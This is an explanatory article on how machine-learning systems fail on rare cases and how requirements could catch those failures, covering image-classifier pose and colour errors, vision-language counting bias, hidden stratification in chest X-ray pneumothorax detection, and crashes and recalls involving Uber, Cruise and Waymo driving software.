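A familiar object can look unusual because of its position and angle, as well as its colour or texture. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered detailed three-dimensional computer models of 30 objects, most of them vehicles, against a plain grey background. Inception-v3, a later ImageNet network, labelled 83 per cent of standard upright views correctly. The researchers then placed and rotated each object at random. The network labelled the median object correctly in 3.1 per cent of these pictures, and was right on 3.5 per cent of three million pictures of the school bus.

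Those figures aren't error rates for real roads, because random placement produces buses standing on their front ends, tiny in the distance, or so close that they overflow the picture. But a tilt of only about 8 degrees could turn a right answer into a wrong one, and school buses do end up on their sides after crashes, when recognising them is important.

Alcorn and colleagues also tried to fix the fault with more data. They trained a version of AlexNet on ImageNet plus 1,300 pictures of each of 30 objects in poses that had caused confident mistakes. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7 per cent to 6.7 per cent. For seven other objects of the same kinds, such as a different model of the same vehicle type, the error rate was still 89 per cent.

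The researchers suspected that the remedy had introduced a new spurious correlation. All the added pictures had a plain grey background, so the network could have used the grey to tell them from ordinary photographs. They thought that adding many more objects might help, but good three-dimensional models were too expensive for them to test this.

One example requirement was for at least 200 pictures of green school buses. A supplier could meet it with 200 pictures of a single bus in a single car park, and the network might learn to recognise little besides that bus. The requirement should also specify how many different buses and backgrounds the pictures must include.

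### Why newer models might recognise the bus

All these networks are old. Many recent systems use vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and reply in text. Developers train them on far larger collections of text and pictures than ImageNet, and there is a reasonable case that such a model would recognise a green school bus even if nobody had deliberately included one in its training data.

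A vision-language model isn't restricted to a fixed list of labels, so unlike the classifier in Brown's slides, it can output "a school bus painted green". Its training text also describes school buses by features other than color, such as what they carry and what is written on them.

These models can also report a colour that contradicts the usual one. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) introduced a set of pictures for testing this, made by asking a model what colour an object is, picking one of the five least likely answers at random, and recolouring the object to match. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 of these pictures, including a blue strawberry, with models of 3 to 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It examines cases in which a model answers "blue" when asked about the strawberry in the picture and "red" when asked what colour strawberries usually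 are. Even small models can evidently distinguish an object's colour in a picture from its usual colour, but these cases were selected, so they don't show how often models do this.

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) has a similar example, a rainbow-coloured bearskin hat. When a model answered "rainbow" instead of the usual "black", the oddly coloured regions of the picture had the most influence on the answer, so the model had used the right evidence.

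A model trained on a very large collection of pictures may not need to generalise to recognise a green school bus. People repaint retired school buses as campers and post photographs of them, so the collection probably contains green ones already. Those pictures would help the model, but a correct answer would then be poor evidence that it can handle the next unusual vehicle. Outsiders can rarely search the training pictures to check whether green buses are among them.

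### Five-legged pumas

The opposing evidence comes mostly from counting tasks. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made small changes to pictures of familiar things. They gave dogs a fifth leg, added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and removed pieces from chessboards. They asked five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

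All five models identified every subject and gave every count correctly on the unaltered pictures. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17 per cent overall and 2 per cent for animals' legs. About three quarters of all their answers were what would normally be true of the subject, such as four legs for a puma. When asked directly whether a five-legged animal had four legs, or an equivalent question about another subject, the models were right 25 per cent of the time.

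Vo and colleagues also found that the models' internal data largely contained the correct leg counts. A simple classifier that received only the output of the image-processing part got the counts right 95 per cent of the time. The information seems to be lost later, when the model turns what it has extracted from the picture into words. If so, a shortage of pictures of five-legged animals is only part of the problem, and adding more might not fix it.

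Telling the models to check their answers, telling them to rely only on the picture, and showing them examples of five-legged pumas did little to improve accuracy. Longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40 per cent, but reasoning beyond that point lowered it. Models trained specifically to count averaged 36 per cent, so targeted training helps, but most of their answers were still wrong.

Later work finds the same pattern in a wider range of models. *CounterCount* (Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey, 2026) tested 16 models on pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. Average accuracy fell from 91.6 per cent on the ordinary pictures to 49.5 per cent on the altered ones, and most of the wrong answers gave the usual count. People scored 98.9 and 97.5 per cent respectively, so the altered pictures were easy to read.

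*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) extends the comparison beyond counting, with these accuracies:

| Kind of question | GPT-5, original | GPT-5, altered | Claude Sonnet 4, original | Claude Sonnet 4, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether something is present | 97% | 58% | 89% | 62% |
| Counting | 93% | 15% | 84% | 20% |
| Fashion | 68% | 44% | 56% | 43% |
| Industry | 73% | 85% | 78% | 67% |
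| Medical | 61% | 32% | 48% | 42% |

Both models were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals in nearly every comparison, and most of their wrong answers on altered pictures matched what would normally be there. GPT-5 was an exception on the industrial pictures, where it did better on the altered versions, so unusual content doesn't always lower accuracy.

Larger models do not always handle unusual-looking objects better. In the same comparison, the larger of two Qwen3-VL models scored 74 per cent on altered pictures when asked whether something was present, and the smaller scored 32 per cent, but both scored below 15 per cent on counting. In two other model families, Vo and colleagues found that larger versions tended to give the usual answer more often than smaller ones.

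The results on colour don't agree well. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports that most models answered only about 30 per cent of questions about object colour correctly on pictures chosen to defy common sense, and that they were also weak at naming the objects. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that models readily report a blue strawberry. Differences in the wording of the questions and the difficulty of the pictures probably explain some of the disagreement.

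### Which usual answer the green bus would get

The counting errors in Vo's experiment don't translate directly into errors about the bus. The models recognised the puma but miscounted its legs. The equivalent mistake would be to recognise a green school bus by its shape but report that it is yellow. A model that made this mistake would still classify the bus as civilian.

A more dangerous mistake would be to classify the vehicle as an army bus, which it resembles because it is large and green with a row of windows. The words "Greenville High School" would contradict that, but the counting results suggest that a model can easily overlook such a detail, even when it is plainly visible. The surroundings could also affect the answer, since removing the backgrounds in Vo's pictures raised accuracy from 17 to 38 per cent. A model might therefore classify the same bus differently outside a school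 than beside a barracks.

A current model would probably name the bus correctly in a clear photograph from the side. No published test seems to have measured how often models do so, or how they answer when asked whether a repainted school bus is military.

### A good average and the same bus every morning

VGG16 scores well on ordinary photographs of school buses, correctly labelling 42 of the 50 in ImageNet's test set, or 84 per cent. If one school bus in 1,000 has an unusual colour, and the network gets only 7 per cent of those right, its accuracy on all school buses falls from 84.0 to 83.9 per cent, a drop too small to notice. A random test set of 50 school buses would contain an oddly coloured one only about one time in twenty.

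The mistakes are also concentrated on unusually coloured buses rather than spread evenly across all of them. When a fault depends on colour, a model can average 84 per cent by labelling most yellow buses correctly, yet mislabel the green bus from Greenville nearly every morning. A safety requirement has to protect the children on that bus too, and designers can't offset the risk to those children against good results for everyone else.

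A second model may not catch the first one's mistakes. Alcorn and colleagues took poses that Inception-v3 had confidently mislabelled and tested them on AlexNet and ResNet-50, which had been trained on the same photographs. For the median object, both networks got more than 99 per cent of these images wrong. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different collection, recognised the school bus in all 36 standard views but in only 4 of the 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled.

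Average accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, whether the network calls a school bus a minibus or a troop carrier. The requirement that a change of colour should make the network label a civilian vehicle as military in no more than one picture in 1,000 concerns only the second kind of mistake, and general accuracy scores don't measure that rate. A team has to measure it separately with pictures of recoloured vehicles, and repeat the test whenever an outside supplier updates the model.

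## Chest X-rays: rare kinds of case hidden inside one label

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Without treatment, some forms lead to circulatory collapse and respiratory failure, according to *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology*. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. An X-ray can therefore show an untreated pneumothorax or one with the drain already in place, and most data sets give both the same label.

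Treated and untreated cases are then subclasses, meaning distinct kinds of case that share one label. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subclasses that affect how a model trains, how well it appears to perform and what happens to patients.

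### A detector that did better on treated patients

Their main example uses ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes made by an existing copy of CheXNet, a well-known network trained on this collection. Many of the pneumothoraces it had missed showed no chest drain. Luke Oakden-Rayner, himself a radiologist, then marked every pneumothorax in the test set as "chest drain" or "no chest drain", and the team rescored the same model on each subclass.

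| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Share found when half of the other pictures raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 94% |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 99% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 85% |

AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen picture with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen picture without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. When the model detected a pneumothorax, it was right 90 per cent of the time on pictures with drains and 60 per cent of the time on those without.

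Drains appeared in 80 per cent of the pneumothorax cases. An 80:20 weighted average of the lower two rows would give 0.91 and 96 per cent, slightly above the overall figures, and the paper does not explain the difference. The AUC for each subclass still differs significantly from the overall AUC.

### How the average hides the untreated patients

Suppose the test set holds 1,000 pneumothoraces, 800 treated with drains and 200 untreated. At the rates in the last column, the model misses 8 of the treated patients and 30 of the untreated ones. Untreated patients are a fifth of the cases and nearly four fifths of the misses, yet the model finds 96 per cent of all cases. If it missed 60 untreated patients instead of 30, it would still find 93 per cent of all cases.

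A hospital would want such a detector to flag new X-rays that no doctor has read. The patients in those X-rays have no drain yet, because doctors insert one after the diagnosis. The model misses 15 in 100 of these patients, not 4 in 100.

Untreated patients are also the ones in most danger. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that a pneumothorax poses almost no risk to a patient once it has been treated, but can be life-threatening if it hasn't. If the software misses a pneumothorax that already has a drain in it, the medical team knows about it anyway, but if it misses an untreated one, possibly nobody knows. Radiologists commonly overlook small untreated cases too, so a second reader would be most useful for these.

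An average allows even larger gaps than this. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for the lowest score that a subgroup can have:

lowest possible score = 1 − (1 − overall score) / (subgroup's share of the cases)

If the overall score is 84 per cent, the score for a group that makes up 47 per cent of the cases could be as low as 66 per cent. A smaller group's score could be even lower. In *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon imagine doctors and a cancer detector that each find 95 per cent of cancers. A rare, aggressive type makes up 5 per cent of those cancers. By the same arithmetic, the detector could miss every aggressive cancer and still match the doctors' overall detection rate.

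### Whether the model was looking for the drain

The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 may exist because the model used the drain as a cue, a spurious correlation like green paint. Untreated pneumothoraces may also be harder to see, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept could exaggerate the difference.

Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, partly separate the two by comparing only the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces. They tested eight foundation models, which are networks that developers train on large collections and then adapt to particular tasks. With a simple classifier on top, the model MedImageInsights scored 0.967 on small cases with a drain and 0.500 on those without. None of the eight exceeded 0.583 without a drain. Further training of the whole network raised MedImageInsights to 0.720 on those cases and left a wide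 gap. (The paper calls these scores sensitivity, the share of cases found, in its text and AUC in a table. A score of 0.5 is poor on either reading.)

The drain was a useful cue in this data. By the paper's counts, 74 per cent of the pictures with a pneumothorax showed a drain, compared with 11 per cent of the others. A program that only checked for a drain would be right 81 per cent of the time.

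Li and colleagues also trained the models to outline the trapped air. On small cases, no outline scored above 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match, and scores were no better when a drain was present. Models that confidently reported a pneumothorax next to a drain mostly could not show where the air was.

*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) adds a test that does not depend on how visible the pneumothorax is, because it uses X-rays that show none. On these X-rays, which came from the same source as ChestX-ray14, the MedCLIP model's confidence that a pneumothorax was present was higher when there was a drain. Its confidence was still lower than for real cases, so the drain was one influence among several.

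### The pictures were already there

Unlike the green school bus, untreated pneumothoraces did appear in the data. They made up a fifth of the test cases, and "pneumothorax" was the right label for them. But no second label recorded whether an X-ray showed a drain, so counting the examples under each of the 14 labels would not have revealed the problem.

This kind of gap takes less work to fill than a lack of green buses, because a radiologist only had to add one label to pictures the team already had.

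The detector's purpose is to find people who need treatment, and a chest doctor knows that a drain means treatment has begun. Anyone who considered that purpose could also have required drain labels in advance. A checkable requirement might read: "Each test picture labelled 'pneumothorax' shall also be labelled 'drain' or 'no drain'. At least 500 of these pictures shall show no drain, and the detector shall meet its sensitivity target on the no-drain pictures alone."

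Another 100,000 X-rays from the same hospital would probably not have fixed the fault, since most of the new pneumothoraces would have had drains too. Hospitals take X-rays as part of patient care, including to check a drain after inserting it, and ChestX-ray14 averages 3.6 pictures per patient. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon recommend collecting more cases of the subclass the model handles poorly instead of ten thousand more random cases. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* instead excluded every picture with a drain. Its two systems reached AUCs above 0.94, but they were tested on different pictures, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 0.77.

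Drain labels are still scarce. CheXpert, another large public collection of chest X-rays, does not include them. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a second network to recognise drains, starting from labels that another group had added to some of the pictures, and then discarded every picture for which the network's prediction was uncertain.

### Rarity, subtlety and bad labels

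A model can perform poorly on a subclass for reasons other than a spurious cue. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994. It found 98.1 per cent of 643 fractures, but only 91.1 per cent of the 81 in the cervical location and 90.0 per cent of the 38 that a radiologist classed as subtle. About 7 of its 12 misses were cervical fractures.

MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", shows that a model can perform worse on a subclass even when it is common. Worn joints were the most common abnormality that the team examined, at 43 per cent, but the model's AUC for them was 0.76, compared with 0.91 overall. Metal implants made up only 11 per cent and had an AUC of 0.98, since metal stands out on an X-ray. The original labels also marked only 60 per cent of the worn joints as abnormal. The other 40 per cent trained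 the model to classify worn joints as normal, and more images with labels of that quality would have done the same.

To check that having few training examples can by itself lower accuracy, the team used CIFAR-100, a collection of small everyday photographs in which each broad label covers five known subclasses. They trained a network on the broad labels, then removed three quarters of the mountain pictures from the training set and trained it again. Accuracy on mountains fell from 90 to 71 per cent, while accuracy on their broad label fell only from 87 to 82 per cent.

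### Finding subclasses nobody has labelled

Specialists can list the subclasses beforehand and label them in the test set. This suits a written requirement, because developer and customer can agree on the list before anyone trains a model. Like any list of conditions, it can omit cases or grow too long to be practical, and new treatments can make it outdated. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon mention a skin-disease data set with more than 2,000 diagnostic categories that still omitted some important visual differences, such as a doctor's pen marks on the skin. They suggest testing only the subclasses that are dangerous to miss and on which the model is likely to perform badly. For pneumothorax, these include the cases without a drain.

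Auditing errors doesn't require a list. The radiologist found the drain problem by looking at what the missed cases had in common. This works only if a person can see the pattern in a manageable number of pictures. An audit will probably miss a dangerous disease that accounts for two errors out of several hundred, or a difference that people can't see.

A program can also search for subclasses by clustering, which groups pictures whose internal features in the network are similar. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues sorted the pneumothorax cases this way and compared a group with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17 per cent of the first group and 84 per cent of the second, so a person who looked at both would soon have noticed the difference. The same method failed on MURA, where implants made up 29 per cent of one group and 26 per cent of the other, a difference too small to be of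 much use.

Better clustering finds more weak groups, but they can be hard to interpret. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, applied a newer method to a model that detects enlarged hearts. It repeatedly found groups of X-rays on which the model was less than 60 per cent accurate, although accuracy on most groups was around 90 per cent. Splitting the same X-rays by 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex and other illnesses, revealed no group that weak. The weak groups did not match any of those attributes well, so a team may be unable to tell a hospital what kind of extra X-rays it needs.

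The method also sorts pictures partly by the model's own answers, which can produce groups made up mostly of one type of mistake. In skin pictures, Bissoto and colleagues found a group of 721 harmless lesions and 17 malignant ones on which accuracy was 5 per cent. This group may represent a real kind of lesion, or it may be largely false alarms.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes another limitation of clustering. Training makes a network less sensitive to differences that do not help with its task, such as small variations in how a machine takes the picture. Those differences may then be too faint in the network's features for clustering to detect, even if they still cause errors.

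### What makers of medical AI report

Studies still don't usually report results by subclass, even for the simplest groups. Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 validation studies of commercial radiology products and found 77 that gave both patient numbers and results by sex, age or ethnicity. Recent studies were not significantly more likely to do so than older ones. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) examined 903 AI devices on the US Food and Drug Administration's list. Of the 505 with a reported clinical study, 29 per cent had information on sex subgroups and 23 per cent on age subgroups. In Japan, *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no results by age, sex or ethnicity for any approved product in its sample.

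These reviews count demographic groups, which would not reveal the drain problem. A detector could perform equally well for men and women, young and old, while missing untreated patients in every group. In other fields too, a model can do worse on some kinds of finding for reasons that demographics don't explain. In mammography, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* reports that a model was more likely to miss architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, even after adjusting for breast density, race and age.

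### Training for the worst-served group

Ordinary training lowers the average penalty over all examples. Once a team knows the subclasses, it can instead use group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which calculates the average penalty within each subclass and works to lower the highest one.

Suppose the average penalty is 0.1 for treated patients and 0.6 for untreated ones, who are a fifth of the cases. The overall average is 0.20. Changing these penalties to 0.2 and 0.4 would raise the overall average to 0.24, so ordinary training would not make that adjustment. Group DRO would, because it lowers the worst group's penalty from 0.6 to 0.4.

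*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes reports of significant gains for the worst group in standard tests, but warns that the resulting model can remain about as biased as before. The method needs a group label on every training and validation picture. Oakden-Rayner labelled drains only in the test set, which is enough to reveal the fault but not to train against it. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes alternatives that need fewer labels. Some of them concentrate on examples that are hard for the model, but with labels like MURA's, many of those examples would be worn joints wrongly labelled normal.

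Small groups cause problems even when the labels are right. The model can memorise the few examples it has, or training can focus too much on one hard group and too little on the rest. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), a paper on chest scans, addresses the second problem with a penalty that keeps the groups' weights from differing too much. One of its groups, women with squamous cell carcinoma, a type of lung cancer, had five training scans. Extra weight gives those five more influence on training, but a team that wants the model to recognise the disease in other women still has to collect more scans.

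## Three road crashes with road users that the driving software handled wrongly

An automated driving system, meaning the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver, has more to do than the chest X-ray detectors, which only had to label a picture. It detects and classifies the objects around the car, predicts where each one will go, and plans a path and speed that avoid them. An error at any of these steps can cause a crash, and more training examples help with only some of the steps.

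Suppose a car hits a man on a mobility scooter. If the detector missed him because its training set had no scooters, data were missing. If it detected him but the designers had not allowed for scooters leaving the pavement, the design lacked an assumption. The software may also have detected him and predicted his path correctly, but failed to brake because of some other rule. To tell whether missing data caused the crash, one can ask whether the car would have stopped with any number of extra training examples and the rest of the software unchanged.

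### Tempe, March 2018: a woman pushing a bicycle

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was walking a bicycle across North Mill Avenue where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's recordings to reconstruct how the software had classified her. After the first radar detection, the software classified her using lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

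| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
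| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected her from about 350 feet away but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross in front of the car.

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class, which for a vehicle was normally to continue along its lane. When the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's earlier positions. Each time this happened to the woman, the software had no record of her walking and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When it kept her in one class long enough to record several new positions, the class was wrong, and it predicted that she would travel along the left lane like a car or a cyclist.

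The pedestrian's actual movement was easy to extrapolate. Based on the NTSB's lane widths, she walked about 10 feet between 5.6 and 3.9 seconds before impact. At that pace she would enter the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact, which is when the software recorded her as partly in it. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet away and could have stopped in about 140 feet within the software's braking limits.

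The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software assigned no goal to people outside crosswalks. It could still predict from their speed and direction that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

The report is less clear about why the system never classified her as a pedestrian. In one passage, the NTSB attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk and to a design that did not account for jaywalkers. Its later analysis says that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking, and that identifying objects is hard for any driving system. Too few training pictures of people pushing bicycles could also explain why her classification kept changing, but the NTSB's account of the classifier does not cover its training data.

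More training pictures like that might have saved her, because the software would have kept her history if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. But the rule that discarded an object's history when its class changed would have remained, so the next object with an unstable class would have been in the same danger. The documented faults are therefore in the design, and missing training examples are only a possible contributor.

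The software did not place her in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, and another fault then delayed the braking. Uber worried that false alarms would cause hard braking, so it had programmed the system to withhold emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. After that second, the system would brake as hard as it was allowed to only if this could prevent the crash, not if it could only make the impact less severe. The operator had a television show streaming on her phone and looked up about a second before the collision.

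Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

### What Uber knew about jaywalkers

Uber could have required the software to handle jaywalkers, because it already trained its operators to watch for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Operators told investigators that they routinely came across jaywalkers while testing, and Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The cars' cameras recorded continuously, so Uber probably had footage of such crossings. The NTSB concluded that a company testing in a city should anticipate people crossing away from crosswalks.

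Accident statistics would have given less warning. The records for that stretch of road listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries in ten years, so a team that chose its test conditions from crash records could have left jaywalkers out.

Two requirements would have addressed the design faults directly: "The software shall treat crossing the road as a possible goal of any pedestrian, wherever they are" and "When an object's class changes, the software shall keep its earlier positions". Neither is a data requirement, and a reviewer could have checked both by reading the code.

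Uber made both changes after the crash and stopped delaying emergency braking. It then simulated the crash with a September 2018 version of the software, which classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Keeping her tracking history does not explain why the software now classified her correctly. The reason may be a change the NTSB mentions in how the software combined data from its sensors, but Uber could also have retrained the classifier.

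### San Francisco, March 2023: a bus that bends

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by the robotaxi company Cruise ran into the back of an articulated San Francisco city bus, which had two sections connected by a flexible joint. The official account is Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023). Manufacturers file Part 573 reports to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, of a recall.

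When the bus pulled out of a stop ahead of the car, the software detected both its front and rear sections. The bus then moved into the car's lane, and its rear section completely hid the front one. When the bus began to slow down, the software wrongly determined that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would keep moving with it. The car therefore started braking too late.

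The software predicted the movement of the bus's visible rear section from an outdated estimate of its hidden front section, even though the rear was the only section the car could still measure. If the rear was slowing, the front had to be slowing as well. The software was right to assume that the two sections travel together, and to keep track of the one it could no longer see, as a car should also do when a child runs behind a parked van.

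The software correctly detected both sections of the bus but then used that information wrongly, so more pictures of articulated buses would not have helped it detect the bus.

It is harder to say whether better data would have helped the prediction step. Cruise does not specify whether that step was learned or written as rules, and it entered "NR", for "not reported", in the form's field for the cause. The dates are weak evidence against a data problem. The behaviour began with a software release on 12 January, 70 days before the crash, and Cruise installed a fix on all its cars two days after the crash. A long-standing gap in the training data would probably have caused trouble before January, and two days is very little time to collect new examples and train on them. But a software release can include a newly trained model, so a data problem is still possible.

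In a longer report attached to the form, Cruise called the crash an "anomalous occurrence". It did require an unusual sequence of events that few engineers would have written down in advance. The car had to detect both sections of the bus, then lose sight of the front one, and the bus had to slow down close to the car within a few seconds.

They could have covered this case without foreseeing it by writing a requirement such as "The predicted speed of a vehicle shall stay consistent with the measured speed of any part of it that is in view". This requirement would also apply to lorries with trailers and to trams. Similarly, the requirement that colour vary independently of the label covers a green school bus without naming one. A tester could check the speed requirement by replaying recorded drives with the front sections of long vehicles deleted from the sensor data.

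### Phoenix, December 2023: a pickup towed at an angle

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards. The truck was improperly driving straight ahead in the shared center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the travel lane on the right. A driverless car from Waymo, another robotaxi company, came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck carried on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speeds. Nobody was injured, and neither Waymo car was carrying passengers.

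A pickup towed backwards has its steerable front wheels at the rear. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) explains that when a towed vehicle's rearmost wheels are turned sharply, it stays at an angle instead of tracking behind the truck. The software could then predict the towed vehicle's movement wrongly. In a public statement, Waymo (2024) attributed the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles.

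Neither account gives the path the software predicted. Most trailers line up behind the vehicle pulling them, so the software may have predicted that the pickup would swing back into the turn lane and leave the travel lane clear. This guess would explain both collisions.

If so, the software relied on a wrong assumption about towed vehicles, which could have come from a written rule or from the training data. If engineers wrote it as a rule, extra recordings of crooked tows would have made no difference until somebody changed the rule. A learned predictor is instead trained on recorded traffic to predict where each vehicle went next from where it had just been. If nearly every towed vehicle in the recordings was properly lined up, the predictor would have learned to expect that, without any engineer deciding it.

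In a learned predictor, a missing assumption can be the same fault as missing data, so training on recorded or simulated crooked tows might fix it. Waymo also entered "NR" for the cause, so outsiders can't tell which kind of fault this was. The filing does support the conclusion that the software detected the pickup but predicted its movement wrongly.

Waymo began installing new software on 20 December 2023 and finished on 12 January 2024. It filed the recall on 16 February, after several discussions with NHTSA. The recall covered 444 driving systems, all of which already had the fix.

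Waymo described such a tow as exceptionally rare. But every car in a fleet can have the same fault, and one crookedly towed pickup was enough to cause two crashes within minutes. Two human drivers might also have misjudged the pickup, but the first driver's mistake would not have made the second's nearly certain.

### Flooded roads: detected, but not avoided

The towed pickup was at least an odd sight. Waymo's recalls in 2026 included some over much more familiar hazards.

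On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026) reports that the water swept the car away in San Antonio, Texas. The recall covered 3,791 driving systems, which Waymo said tended to slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads without stopping.

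Waymo had foreseen floods, since its software already had a way to detect water that might be too deep. The company also wrote that it responded with "additional" restrictions on when and where the cars could drive, which suggests it already had some for bad weather.

The filing does not show whether Waymo had ever required the cars to stop for such water. Slowing down may have been a deliberate compromise, because stopping on a fast road for every large puddle would create a different danger. More examples of floodwater of known depth could reduce the software's uncertainty about what it has detected. But a rule to stop whenever the water might be too deep would have kept this car out of the water without new data.

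Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May. In the interim, it narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. This works only if the company can identify those roads in time. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

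### Closed freeways: the same failure after a recall

The work-zone recall began with six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. In each, a Waymo car failed to recognise signs closing a freeway ramp and drove past them into a construction zone. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes these zones as "pre-planned". Because the closures were scheduled in advance, the cars could have avoided them without reading the signs, provided that Waymo had the schedule and put it on their maps.

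Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help its cars identify closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, told CBS News that there were construction signs and lights, and that the car sped up.

Waymo says that in the Bay Area events, the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. A car that doesn't recognise a row of cones as a closure may need more training examples of closures. More examples won't fix a car that recognises the closure but drives into it to avoid something else, because that car needs a different order of priorities. Waymo does not break down the seven events by fault.

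When Waymo first filed this recall, on 17 June, it promised software that would avoid construction zones and detect when a car was inside one. By 29 June it had updated every driverless car. The new software was meant to recognise the zones better, give them priority over other hazards, and slow the car down when it might be in one. Waymo had also changed its operations to identify planned closures.

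The incursions resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three cars entered a construction zone on a California freeway on 5 November, and that another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic the next day. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November. Waymo then recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire fleet, and took them off freeways while it worked on a remedy. It issued a separate recall the same day because its cars did not always stay stopped for police hand signals.

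All of this was foreseeable, because roadworks are part of ordinary driving and the Phoenix closures had been planned. The filings don't describe what Waymo required of its software before April, so it's unclear from them whether Waymo had omitted closed lanes from the requirements or had included them and tested too little.

By July, though, Waymo had told the regulator in writing what the software should do around closed lanes, so in the autumn incidents the software failed to meet a stated aim. But nobody can check whether the software meets the aim to "improve the recognition of freeway construction zones", because it does not specify which kinds of closure the cars must recognise, or how reliably. A checkable version could list the ways crews close a lane, such as with signs, cones, barriers and police vehicles, and set a maximum number of missed closures for each in a test by day and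 by night. The California department has not published such a limit either. It will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

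## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025–2026

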